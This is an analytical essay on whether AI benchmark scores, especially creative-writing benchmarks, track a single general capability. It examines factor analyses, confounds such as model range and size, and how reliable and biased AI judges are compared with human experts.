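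The index can't show that there is one general capability, because it would produce one number per model even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. The index's fit to the scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. Its errors also followed a familiar pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

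Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks in the index, including one for creative writing, Lech Mazur Writing, in which seven AI judges graded stories against a rubric. The index also includes GDPval, an open-ended benchmark of tasks from paid professional work. Epoch AI leaves out Arena's ratings and all other chess-style ratings because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

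A correlation between Mazur's scores and the index is therefore slightly circular. The effect should be small with 59 benchmarks, but a clean comparison would require refitting the index without those scores. The median correlation of 0.90 that Epoch AI reports between the index and the benchmarks it examined has the same problem, because all of those benchmarks feed into the index.

What "general" means here also depends on which benchmarks people build. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example that if several hard coding benchmarks were added to such an index, a model that is strong at coding would rise, partly because the general axis had shifted towards its strengths. Only one of the 59 benchmarks covers fiction, so fiction has had little chance to shift the axis.

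### How a wide range of models inflates agreement

Many of these correlations come from samples that mix old models with new ones, and the mixing can produce agreement by itself. Here are six invented models, ranked from weakest (1) to strongest (6) on two tests:

| Model | Generation | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | old | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| V | old | 2 | 2 | 0 |
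| W | old | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| X | new | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Y | new | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | new | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. Yet within each generation the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. A third generation with the same pattern would raise ρ to 0.80, and a fourth to 0.89. That 0.89 would badly mislead someone choosing between the newest models, because the best of them on one test is the worst on the other.

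Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so there is more room for its ranking to differ from those of other benchmarks.

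One remedy is to subtract the trend over time. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Zhu made a similar adjustment. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor had accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and the adjustment lowered that share by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and so reported the test as failed. In both studies, most of the general factor remained after the adjustment.

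But the adjustment removes real progress, as Zhu notes, because later models benefit from better data and training methods. It also leaves large differences between models of the same age. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, came in versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### Is the common factor just model size?

Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size.

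In Kearns's alternative, size influences several capabilities, which in turn produce the scores. Kearns also replaces the straight line relating capability to score with an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot rise above 100% or fall much below the level of guessing. With these changes, Kearns found three sizeable factors instead of one dominant one. The first relates to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third to following several steps.

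Kearns also fitted a version with the S-curve but without size, which makes it possible to see which change did the work:

| | S-curve only | S-curve and size |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

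The dominant factor is gone from both columns, so the S-curve seems to have broken it up, and adding size made almost no difference. Of the fit measures, AIC and BIC, which penalise a statistical model for complexity, are better with size included, while CFI and RMSEA are slightly better without it. Kearns also reported that the new model predicted held-out tasks better, but this could be chance. The new model did better on 12 of 19 tasks, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

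Model size evidently explains a good part of the agreement between these tasks, but the case that it explains the whole general factor is weak, because a correlation of 0.48 remains after accounting for size. The three new factors also all increase with size, so they are probably somewhat correlated, and a broader factor may explain that correlation.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for the leading commercial models, because the companies mostly don't publish parameter counts. A writing score used as a sign of general capability may rank models correctly and still add little to what a buyer could have guessed from their size and release date.

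### One ability or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce substantial agreement even after all these corrections. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

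The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, but they overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The two worlds produce similar tables of scores, but they have different implications for benchmarks of writing. In the deep world, a model that writes better stories has more of the same ability it uses to write code, so the inference from stories to code should hold even for a model with unusual training. In the contingent world, that inference holds only while the companies that pay for better fiction also pay for better code.

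A third possibility is that tests correlate because each draws on many small skills and the selections overlap. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this against Spearman in 1916, and Krakauer counts it among the standing objections to *g*. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, and every test draws equally on eight of them. Any two tests then share at least six skills, so their correlation is at least 6/8, or 0.75. That is above Epoch's median of 0.73, even though the example assumes no general ability. Under this explanation, a story benchmark would correlate with a coding benchmark to the extent that both need skills such as following instructions and keeping track of details.

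Epoch's analyst treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long practical tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The evidence is thin, since the Claudiness component was barely distinguishable from noise and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, but that training might still carry over to other tasks.

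The analyst also proposes testing whether a benchmark of something unusual, absent from every model's training, correlates with the general dimension. It should in a deep world, but not in a contingent one, because nobody has worked on that ability. The test is hard to run because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Selection also affects the result, since the new benchmarks that attract attention tend to be those on which the best models do badly.

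An experiment would test for a shared ability more directly than correlations between finished models, which cannot establish one however many models the table contains. A developer could take two copies of one model, train one of them further on code alone, and have readers compare stories from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra training improved the stories as well as the code, that would be evidence of a shared ability, and neither size nor release date could explain the improvement.

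### Analyses that find more than one dimension

Before these studies, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found three useful components: a general one, one for reasoning and one for programming. In their paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they cautioned that such results depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. It analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method estimates several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on them. Without using any information about what the benchmarks were for, the method found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, correlated with the reasoning dimension at 0.97,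 so a writing benchmark whose scores closely follow those on MMLU-Pro probably follows this dimension too.

The method also showed that BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. But ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions.

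The first component's share also depends on which models are included. Krakauer divided models by release period and found that the share on four benchmarks was 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation, but the last figure is based on four models, too few to support a trend.

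Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is that 7 of 10 correlations between benchmarks became negative after removing the general component. Removing that component would produce much of this pattern even without specialisation. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, as they did here, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that does better than the component predicts on some benchmarks must do worse on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

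Even within coding, the number of dimensions depends on the benchmark. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed results within single benchmarks and found that the first component explained 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench.

Several factors can predict benchmark scores better than one, even when one factor best summarizes the table. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks based on professional or practical work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one reduced the error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. Three factors did better with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. However, the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

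Sparse data are another obstacle. Analysts have refitted the Epoch index with four skills instead of one: abstract puzzles, science, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills until the analysts added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before.

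None of these analyses could have found a separate writing ability, because a factor shows up only when several benchmarks share it. Epoch's collection has one creative writing benchmark, and those of Zhu, Kearns and Ai2 have none. Testing whether fiction or advice forms a separate dimension would require adding at least three such benchmarks, scored by different graders to rule out correlations caused by a shared grader.

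## Do creative writing scores track general capability?

A simpler check than factor analysis is to correlate each writing benchmark separately with an exam. Schapiro and colleagues did this with MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Ai2 found to follow its general reasoning dimension almost perfectly. They mainly wanted to know whether word puzzles designed to test human creativity predict how creatively language models write, and they used MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for general capability to see how much of any prediction general capability could explain.

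### Three writing benchmarks and one exam

The three writing benchmarks were Arena's creative writing category, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, and an early version of Mazur's benchmark that still used rubric grades from 0 to 10.

| Benchmark | Graders | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Shared variance | Models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | visitors | 0.87 | 76% | 40 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
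| EQ-Bench | one AI judge | 0.77 | 59% | about 26 | 0.55 to 0.89 |
| Mazur | several AI judges | 0.47 | 22% | about 17 | 0.0 to 0.8 |

Shared variance is the square of the correlation. Arena's 76% means that the best straight-line prediction from MMLU-Pro scores accounts for 76% of the variance in its ratings. Because of the squaring, Arena's shared variance is more than three times Mazur's, although its correlation is less than twice as large.

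Much of the contrast between Arena and Mazur in the table comes from the choice of models, not from Arena's voters rewarding capability more than Mazur's judges do. Arena's 40 models score from 22% to 89% on MMLU-Pro, while Mazur's score only from 62% to 87%, and a wider range inflates almost any correlation. Schapiro and colleagues print every model's score, which allows a fairer comparison. On the 17 models that Mazur graded, Arena's correlation with MMLU-Pro falls to about 0.62, and the shared variance falls from 76% to 38%. EQ-Bench rated 14 of those models, and its correlation on them falls to about 0.54. With so few models, the remaining differences between the three benchmarks could easily be chance.

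Correlations of this size allow large exceptions. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both score 81% on MMLU-Pro, but DeepSeek scores well ahead on all three writing benchmarks. Its lead on Arena is 83 points, enough to win 62% of votes, and Mazur's judges gave it 7.7 against Maverick's 6.2. GPT-4o scores 75% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5 scores 87%, yet GPT-4o has the higher writing rating on both Arena and EQ-Bench, though Mazur's judges preferred GPT-5.

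### Validity and specificity

Schapiro and colleagues judge each word puzzle by its validity and its specificity. Validity is the ordinary correlation between models' puzzle scores and their scores on a writing benchmark. Specificity measures how well the puzzle scores predict the part of the writing score that MMLU-Pro does not. To calculate it, they predict each model's writing score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and correlate the remainder with the puzzle scores. This is a semi-partial correlation because it adjusts only the writing scores, not the puzzle scores, for capability.

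With a single measure of capability, $g$, the formula is

$$r(X, Y \mid g) = \frac{v - aR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the puzzle's correlation with the writing benchmark, $a$ is the puzzle's correlation with capability, and $R$ is the writing benchmark's correlation with capability.

Suppose two invented puzzles both correlate at 0.60 with a writing benchmark, and the benchmark correlates at 0.80 with capability. The denominator is then 0.6. If the first puzzle correlates at 0.70 with capability, its specificity is (0.60 − 0.56)/0.6, or 0.07. If the second correlates at 0.30 with capability, its specificity is (0.60 − 0.24)/0.6, or 0.60. The puzzles have equal validity, but the first adds almost no information beyond an exam score.

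The Remote Associates Test, with its "cottage", "swiss", "cake" puzzles, behaves like the first. The Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, behaves more like the second:

| | Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Associates, validity | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Remote Associates, specificity | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Divergent Association, validity | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
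| Divergent Association, specificity | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The correlations for the Remote Associates Test all lose statistical significance after controlling for MMLU-Pro, and Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the test is effectively a proxy for general capability. That seems right for Arena and EQ-Bench, but the correlation of 0.28 for Mazur comes from too few models to rule out a real link.

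Scores on the Divergent Association Task remain significantly related to all three benchmarks, which is surprising because the task is easy to game. A simple program that keeps adding words distant in meaning scores 94, compared with averages of 81 for language models and 78 for people. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of the 40 lists it wrote at the standard randomness setting.

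The same algebra limits the specificity of any writing test. A test that reproduced Arena's creative writing ratings perfectly would have a specificity of only $\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2}$, or 0.49, because those ratings mostly reflect capability, and a test would have to agree less with Arena to score higher.

### Output diversity runs the other way

A novelist who asks a model for twenty plot ideas, rather than one opening chapter, needs the ideas to differ as well as be good. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Hivemind's prompts include requests for advice, such as how to live on 1,000 dollars a month, and its score is higher when the answers are less alike. NoveltyBench also rewards quality, but penalises an answer that does the same job as an earlier one.

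Hivemind and NoveltyBench scores both correlate negatively with MMLU-Pro scores. The correlation is −0.59 for Hivemind, across 21 models, and −0.32 for NoveltyBench, across about 30. With so few models, the NoveltyBench correlation could be chance. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that gets 16% on MMLU-Pro, has the best NoveltyBench score. None of the word puzzles significantly predicted Hivemind or NoveltyBench scores.

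Training may explain part of this. Schapiro and colleagues gave the Divergent Association Task to five models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, the average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the models' lists became more alike, with the number of different words across 40 lists falling from 296 to 97.

A much larger collection of datasets seems to point to a single creative ability. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 text datasets, which they grouped into six areas from storytelling to humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between the areas. But averaging dozens of datasets into six scores can hide a few that correlate negatively with the rest. Most of the datasets also use mechanical scoring such as exact matching, so many are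 not open-ended in the sense used here.

Beaty and colleagues also scored 80 of the models on five tasks only for the novelty and diversity of their responses. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.56 with the main one. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last, while a small Mistral model rose from 69th to third. A model's creativity ranking evidently depends a good deal on whether the score rewards variety.

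### Why a writing score might follow capability

Good writing may depend on general capability, because stories and exams both require skills such as keeping track of details. If reasoning were the main skill they share, improving a model's reasoning should improve its stories.

So far, improvements in reasoning have brought only modest gains in creative writing scores. *R2-Write* (2026) compared models that reason step by step before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and several from the Qwen3 series, with counterparts that do not. Reasoning raised scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than it raised scores on maths. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) applied a method designed to improve reasoning and then checked for side effects on EQ-Bench's writing tasks. Scores mostly held steady, with some gains. These comparisons test for a shared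 ability more directly than correlations do, but they are not decisive, because points on a writing rubric and a maths test are different units, and developers train step-by-step reasoning largely on maths and code.

Voters may also reward capability directly, whether or not it improves the writing. Visitors who ask for a 200-word poem without the letter "e" may well vote for the model that obeyed, even if the other poem is better. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Arena's creative writing ranking of 18 open-weight models with the site's other rankings. The rank correlation was 0.94 with the overall ranking, 0.89 with instruction following, and 0.67 with maths. Some of the agreement probably arises because the rankings share a voting site. The lower correlation with maths is mildly reassuring, because votes that reflected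 only a general liking for certain models should have produced similar correlations across the rankings.

Of the explanations, the range of models has the clearest support, since narrowing it halved Arena's shared variance. A correlation of about 0.6 remains, and these data can't show how much of it comes from the writing and how much from the voters.

### Why a writing score might not

A low correlation has an exciting explanation, that writing is a separate skill, and two duller ones. Noise is the first to check.

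Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, scored 18 models on stiff, repetitive prose and compared the scores with votes from visitors to their site. The correlation was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.37. Measuring the same 18 models more accurately would not narrow that interval, because its width depends on the number of models. They calculate that a study would need about 46 models to cut the margin of error by roughly 40%, and about 64 to halve it, on a transformed scale that statisticians use for correlations. Mazur's correlation of 0.47 has the same problem, and its interval includes both zero and a correlation as high as EQ-Bench's.

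Too few votes are a separate source of noise. Roongta and colleagues simulated voting in which all 18 models were equally bad, and 15 of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that chance would produce. Random error in either score pulls a correlation towards zero, so a ranking this noisy would appear unrelated to capability even if the underlying quality followed it closely. This matters less for Mazur's benchmark, which averaged each model's grade over hundreds of stories.

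The effect of judges' taste is harder to dismiss. If AI judges favour a certain kind of prose, models trained to produce it will score well whatever their general capability. Whether those judges recognise good writing is a separate question.

The best evidence for a separate skill is that scores on the Divergent Association Task predict the part of the writing scores that MMLU-Pro misses, on three benchmarks with different graders. If that part were all noise, nothing would predict it. A program scores the task by measuring distances between words, so the link can't come from a shared AI judge. Further support comes from Beaty and colleagues, who found that telling 18 models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" raised their scores for novelty and diversity. Relative to the variation between models, the increase was about four times as large as the one from switching on reasoning in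 another ten models. This result is less surprising than it sounds, since telling a model to be creative more or less tells it to score well on novelty.

Controlling for MMLU-Pro only partly controls for general capability. MMLU-Pro barely distinguishes six models in the data of Schapiro and colleagues, which all score between 87% and 89%, but their EQ-Bench ratings run from 1301 for GPT-5 to 2019 for GPT-5.4. Some of that gap could be general progress that MMLU-Pro is too easy to measure. The choice of capability test matters in *AGC-Bench* too, where the main creativity score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, 0.77 with a broader index of intelligence tests and 0.53 with a maths index, though each figure covers a somewhat different set of models. The semi-partial formula can include several capability measures at once, which would better test whether anything specific to writing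 remains.

### The dilemma

A writing score is weak evidence of general capability unless it tracks capability closely, and if it does, it adds little to an exam that is cheaper to run and easier to mark.

Arena writing ratings correlate with MMLU-Pro scores at 0.87, and Mazur grades at 0.47. Predicting a model's Arena writing rating from its MMLU-Pro score gives about half the typical error of guessing the average every time. The remaining variation in the rating is, by construction, unrelated to what MMLU-Pro measures. Knowing a model's Mazur grade reduces the typical error in guessing its MMLU-Pro score by only 12%.

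Wang and colleagues argue that creativity requires quality as well as novelty, and that quality depends partly on language skills, reasoning and following instructions. Subtracting everything related to general capability from a creative writing score would therefore remove part of what makes a story good. The remaining score is useful for testing whether a puzzle measures anything an exam doesn't, but a publisher choosing a model should look at the whole score, including the part that could have been predicted from exam results.

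The dilemma doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how well a model writes, since a writing score can be good evidence of that whatever its correlation with MMLU-Pro. The claim about general capability might also survive the dilemma, because a writing benchmark might still separate leading models that get nearly the same exam score, and its ranking might predict how they do on harder work. To show this, researchers would have to check whether, among models with equal exam scores, the better writers also do better on tasks that involve no writing, which none of these studies did.

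## How far does the AI judge shape the result?

AI judges score two of the three writing benchmarks that Schapiro and colleagues compared with MMLU-Pro. Part of the agreement between such benchmarks could therefore be a method effect. Desai and colleagues looked for this effect across many benchmarks, but their result has little bearing on writing.

### Shared format against shared concept

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored a mid-ranked one, and four on which scores depended mainly on following the required answer format. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48.

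Except in summarisation, benchmarks of the same capability agreed no more closely, on average, than benchmarks of different capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. The labels were more informative for refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests, which check whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42.

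The next step was to ask whether format explains agreement better than concept does. For this, the researchers used only the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, since each of those groups contains more than one format. The test works as follows:

1. For every pair of benchmarks, take the rank correlation between their orderings of the models.
2. Record whether the pair shares a concept, and whether it shares a format (multiple choice, free text matched with a stored answer, or free text graded by an AI judge).
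3. Fit a regression that predicts the correlation from both records at once. Each coefficient estimates how much more closely two benchmarks agree when they share that feature, with the other held constant.
4. Shuffle the benchmarks many times and refit, to see how large a coefficient chance alone would produce. An ordinary significance test would be misleading, because each benchmark appears in many pairs.

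The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept, and neither appeared to be due to chance. The researchers then classified format only by whether an AI judge did the grading. The format coefficient rose to 0.526, while the concept coefficient fell to −0.058, so the concept effect had disappeared. At face value, whether an AI judge does the grading matters more than what the benchmark is about.

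### Every AI-judged benchmark in the test was about refusal

The paper's appendices list 20 benchmarks that fit the description of this subset. Nine of them use an AI judge, and all nine are refusal tests. The other 11 consist of eight reasoning benchmarks, two comprehension benchmarks and a single refusal test, SGBench-mcq, which uses multiple choice. The 190 possible pairs divide like this:

| | Both AI-judged, or neither | Only one AI-judged |
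|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 65 | 9 |
| Different concepts | 26 | 90 |

In 155 of the pairs, the benchmarks share both a concept and a format or share neither, so those pairs cannot show whether concept or format matters. Of the 35 pairs that can, 19 involve SGBench-mcq and 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark. Because capability benchmarks agree with one another regardless of concept, those 16 pairs would make a shared concept look unimportant even if the refusal tests agreed only because they are about refusal.

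Showing that AI judging produces agreement would require pairs of AI-judged benchmarks on different subjects, and the subset has none. The 0.526 figure could therefore mostly reflect the difference between refusal tests and the other tests.

SGBench-mcq provides some evidence that the format itself affects how models rank, because its ranking is closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the AI-judged refusal tests. But it is only one benchmark, and choosing between two options is a different task from declining a request, so changing the format may also have changed what the test measures.

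Desai and colleagues checked that the result holds for older and newer models separately, and when the judge is changed. Neither check addresses the confound, because the AI-judged benchmarks all measure refusal.

None of the 56 benchmarks involves writing a story or giving advice. Whether a reply refuses a request is also much closer to a question of fact than whether a story is good. So the study doesn't show how much of the agreement between two writing benchmarks comes from AI judging.

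Another of its analyses gives cleaner evidence that a benchmark's design can matter more than its subject. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated much more closely than, for example, two gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. Design and subject vary separately in this analysis, but it involved no AI judge. There is still no study of writing that follows Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

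### Do AI judges recognise good writing?

A judge's influence on the ranking would matter less if the judge were usually right. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Two writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and a language model expanded the plans. Twenty models answered each prompt five times. A filter removed about 15% of the answers for faults such as bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

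Trained annotators scored the remaining answers from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least a point, and no obvious confounder, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference. This produced 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

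Fourteen language models acted as judges, and on average they picked the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested seven reward models, the kind of program behind Arena's AutoEvals:

| Kind of judge | Number | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0%, 68.7% |
| Reward model that gives only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8%, 62.6% |
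| Reward model that first writes out its reasons | 3 | about 65% | 50.3%, 81.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 81.8% for the models that write out reasons, but that is one model's result on the English pairs. The other two such models scored between 50% and 63%, so writing out reasons does not reliably help. It made no visible difference among the 14 language models either. Two of the score-only models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

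Individual judges varied widely around the average of 53.9%. On 1,200 pairs, random guessing would almost always score between 47% and 53%. Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% on the English pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, so their choices clearly tracked something the annotators valued. Qwen-3-235B scored 46.4%, just below that range, which suggests that its disagreement with the annotators was systematic rather than chance.

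The test is harder than ordinary benchmark grading, because the filter removed the faults that are easiest to spot. A score of 100% is also not a realistic target, because one annotator in three may have disagreed about a pair. The matching for length was loose. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so length may have influenced some of the judges' choices. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

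*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared an AI judge with ordinary readers. It used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent language models. Without knowing who had written what, 115 readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including fluency, originality and surprise. The AI judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the same stories under the same conditions.

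Readers found the two sets about equally creative, averaging 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. Llama gave the human stories 4.90 and the AI stories 5.00. It gave every AI story full marks on creativity and five other dimensions, so its scores on those dimensions could not have ranked the five models. On the human stories, its scores correlated only weakly with readers' scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's, which tends to run lower than Spearman's) was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

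This is better described as a preference for AI prose than as a self-preference bias, the term Tutone and colleagues use, because Llama wrote none of the stories. In a benchmark that contains only AI models, such a preference would not affect the ranking if every model benefited equally, but it would distort the ranking if some models write in a more typical AI style than others.

The human ratings in this comparison have weaknesses. Each story had only about two ratings, and 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. Many may have read the human stories in an AI translation, which could have made the two sets seem more alike. The study also used only one judge and asked it for absolute marks. A judge that gives two stories full marks might still be able to pick the better one in a direct comparison.

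### Single verdicts and whole rankings

Benchmarks rank models by averaging many verdicts, so a ranking can be right even when many of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose experts prefer model A's story to model B's on all 500 prompts, while a judge agrees with them only 55% of the time and its errors are random. A would win about 275 comparisons, with only about a 1% chance of winning fewer than half. But if the judge errs because it favors B's ornate style, B could win most of the comparisons, and adding prompts would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

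*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI judge's marks with experts' marks, both for model averages and for individual texts. The benchmark has 1,302 Chinese writing prompts in 12 genres. For 221 of the prompts, 36 experts marked texts by nine models, with two experts marking each text. When GPT-4o graded with a detailed rubric, the average marks it gave the models correlated at 0.89 with the experts' averages. For individual texts, however, the researchers describe the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the experts' marks as very poor.

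A correlation of 0.89 across nine models is also less impressive than it sounds, because even a crude measure can roughly rank models that differ widely in quality. BLEU-1, an old measure that counts the words a text shares with a reference text, reached 0.75.

Feng and colleagues then compared five AI judges text by text. The judges' marks correlated with one another above 0.5, more closely than most of them did with the experts' marks. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found the same pattern for literature reviews. Its two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension, including those on which they matched experts poorly. This suggests that AI judges share errors, which averaging their marks would not remove.

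In another experiment, Feng and colleagues deliberately damaged 50 texts and graded them again. Under a common method in which the judge chooses its own criteria for each text, removing up to three sentences or paragraphs lowered the average mark of 6.82 by only 0.06. Turning the text into a poem raised it by 0.82. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, these results are stronger evidence of a fault in the grading than any correlation.

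### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

No judge can agree perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves. To see how low this sets the ceiling, suppose each expert's mark is a shared opinion plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are unrelated. If two experts' marks correlate at $r$, a judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would correlate with either expert at

$$\sqrt{r}$$

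In their comparison of AI judges, Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between experts, which puts the ceiling for a judge's correlation with the experts at 0.82. Elsewhere they report 0.87, which would put the ceiling at 0.93. With either figure, disagreement among the experts does not fully explain some judges' poor results on individual texts.

The formula also explains why an AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with one another. For scientific answers, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports agreement beyond chance of 0.59 and 0.55 between two AI judges and the experts, but only 0.48 between experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while experts matched one another 58% of the time, though on only ten pairs. A judge that follows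 the consensus avoids each expert's personal deviations, so neither result means that the judge knows more than the experts.

For stories, the ceiling depends heavily on who is reading and what they are asked. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a collection of 1,056 stories that crowd workers rated on six criteria. The reliability of their averaged ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 across the criteria, so by the same formula, a perfect judge would correlate with those averages at only 0.54 to 0.75. This noise probably partly explains the weak correlations that Tutone and colleagues found, but it cannot explain why Llama gave so many full marks.

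Experts agree more about overall quality than about details. In the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, experts answer 14 yes-or-no questions about a story. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), they agree moderately on individual questions but strongly on the total. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts answered questions about very short stories and agreed most about two stories by an experienced author. An AI judge using a rubric that grades many separate qualities may therefore have to match opinions that experts do not share.

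The formula treats disagreement as noise, but some disagreement about fiction comes from differences in taste. If half the experts like plain prose and half like ornate prose, the judge has no shared opinion to reproduce. High agreement between a judge and a benchmark's experts may therefore mean that the judge matches those particular experts' taste.

### Length, position and self-preference

Recent measurements give mixed evidence for the widely held view that AI judges favour long answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that AI judges' ratings of an answer's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87. The correlation was 0.44 for human raters, presumably because people call a long answer verbose only when it wastes words. This shows that the judges used length as a shortcut for rating verbosity, but not that they gave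 longer answers better scores.

Feng and colleagues found that longer texts got slightly lower marks when models wrote from an outline (a correlation of −0.18) or a one-sentence brief (−0.12), but higher marks when models filled gaps in an existing text (0.38). A fixed penalty for length would have made some of those grades less accurate.

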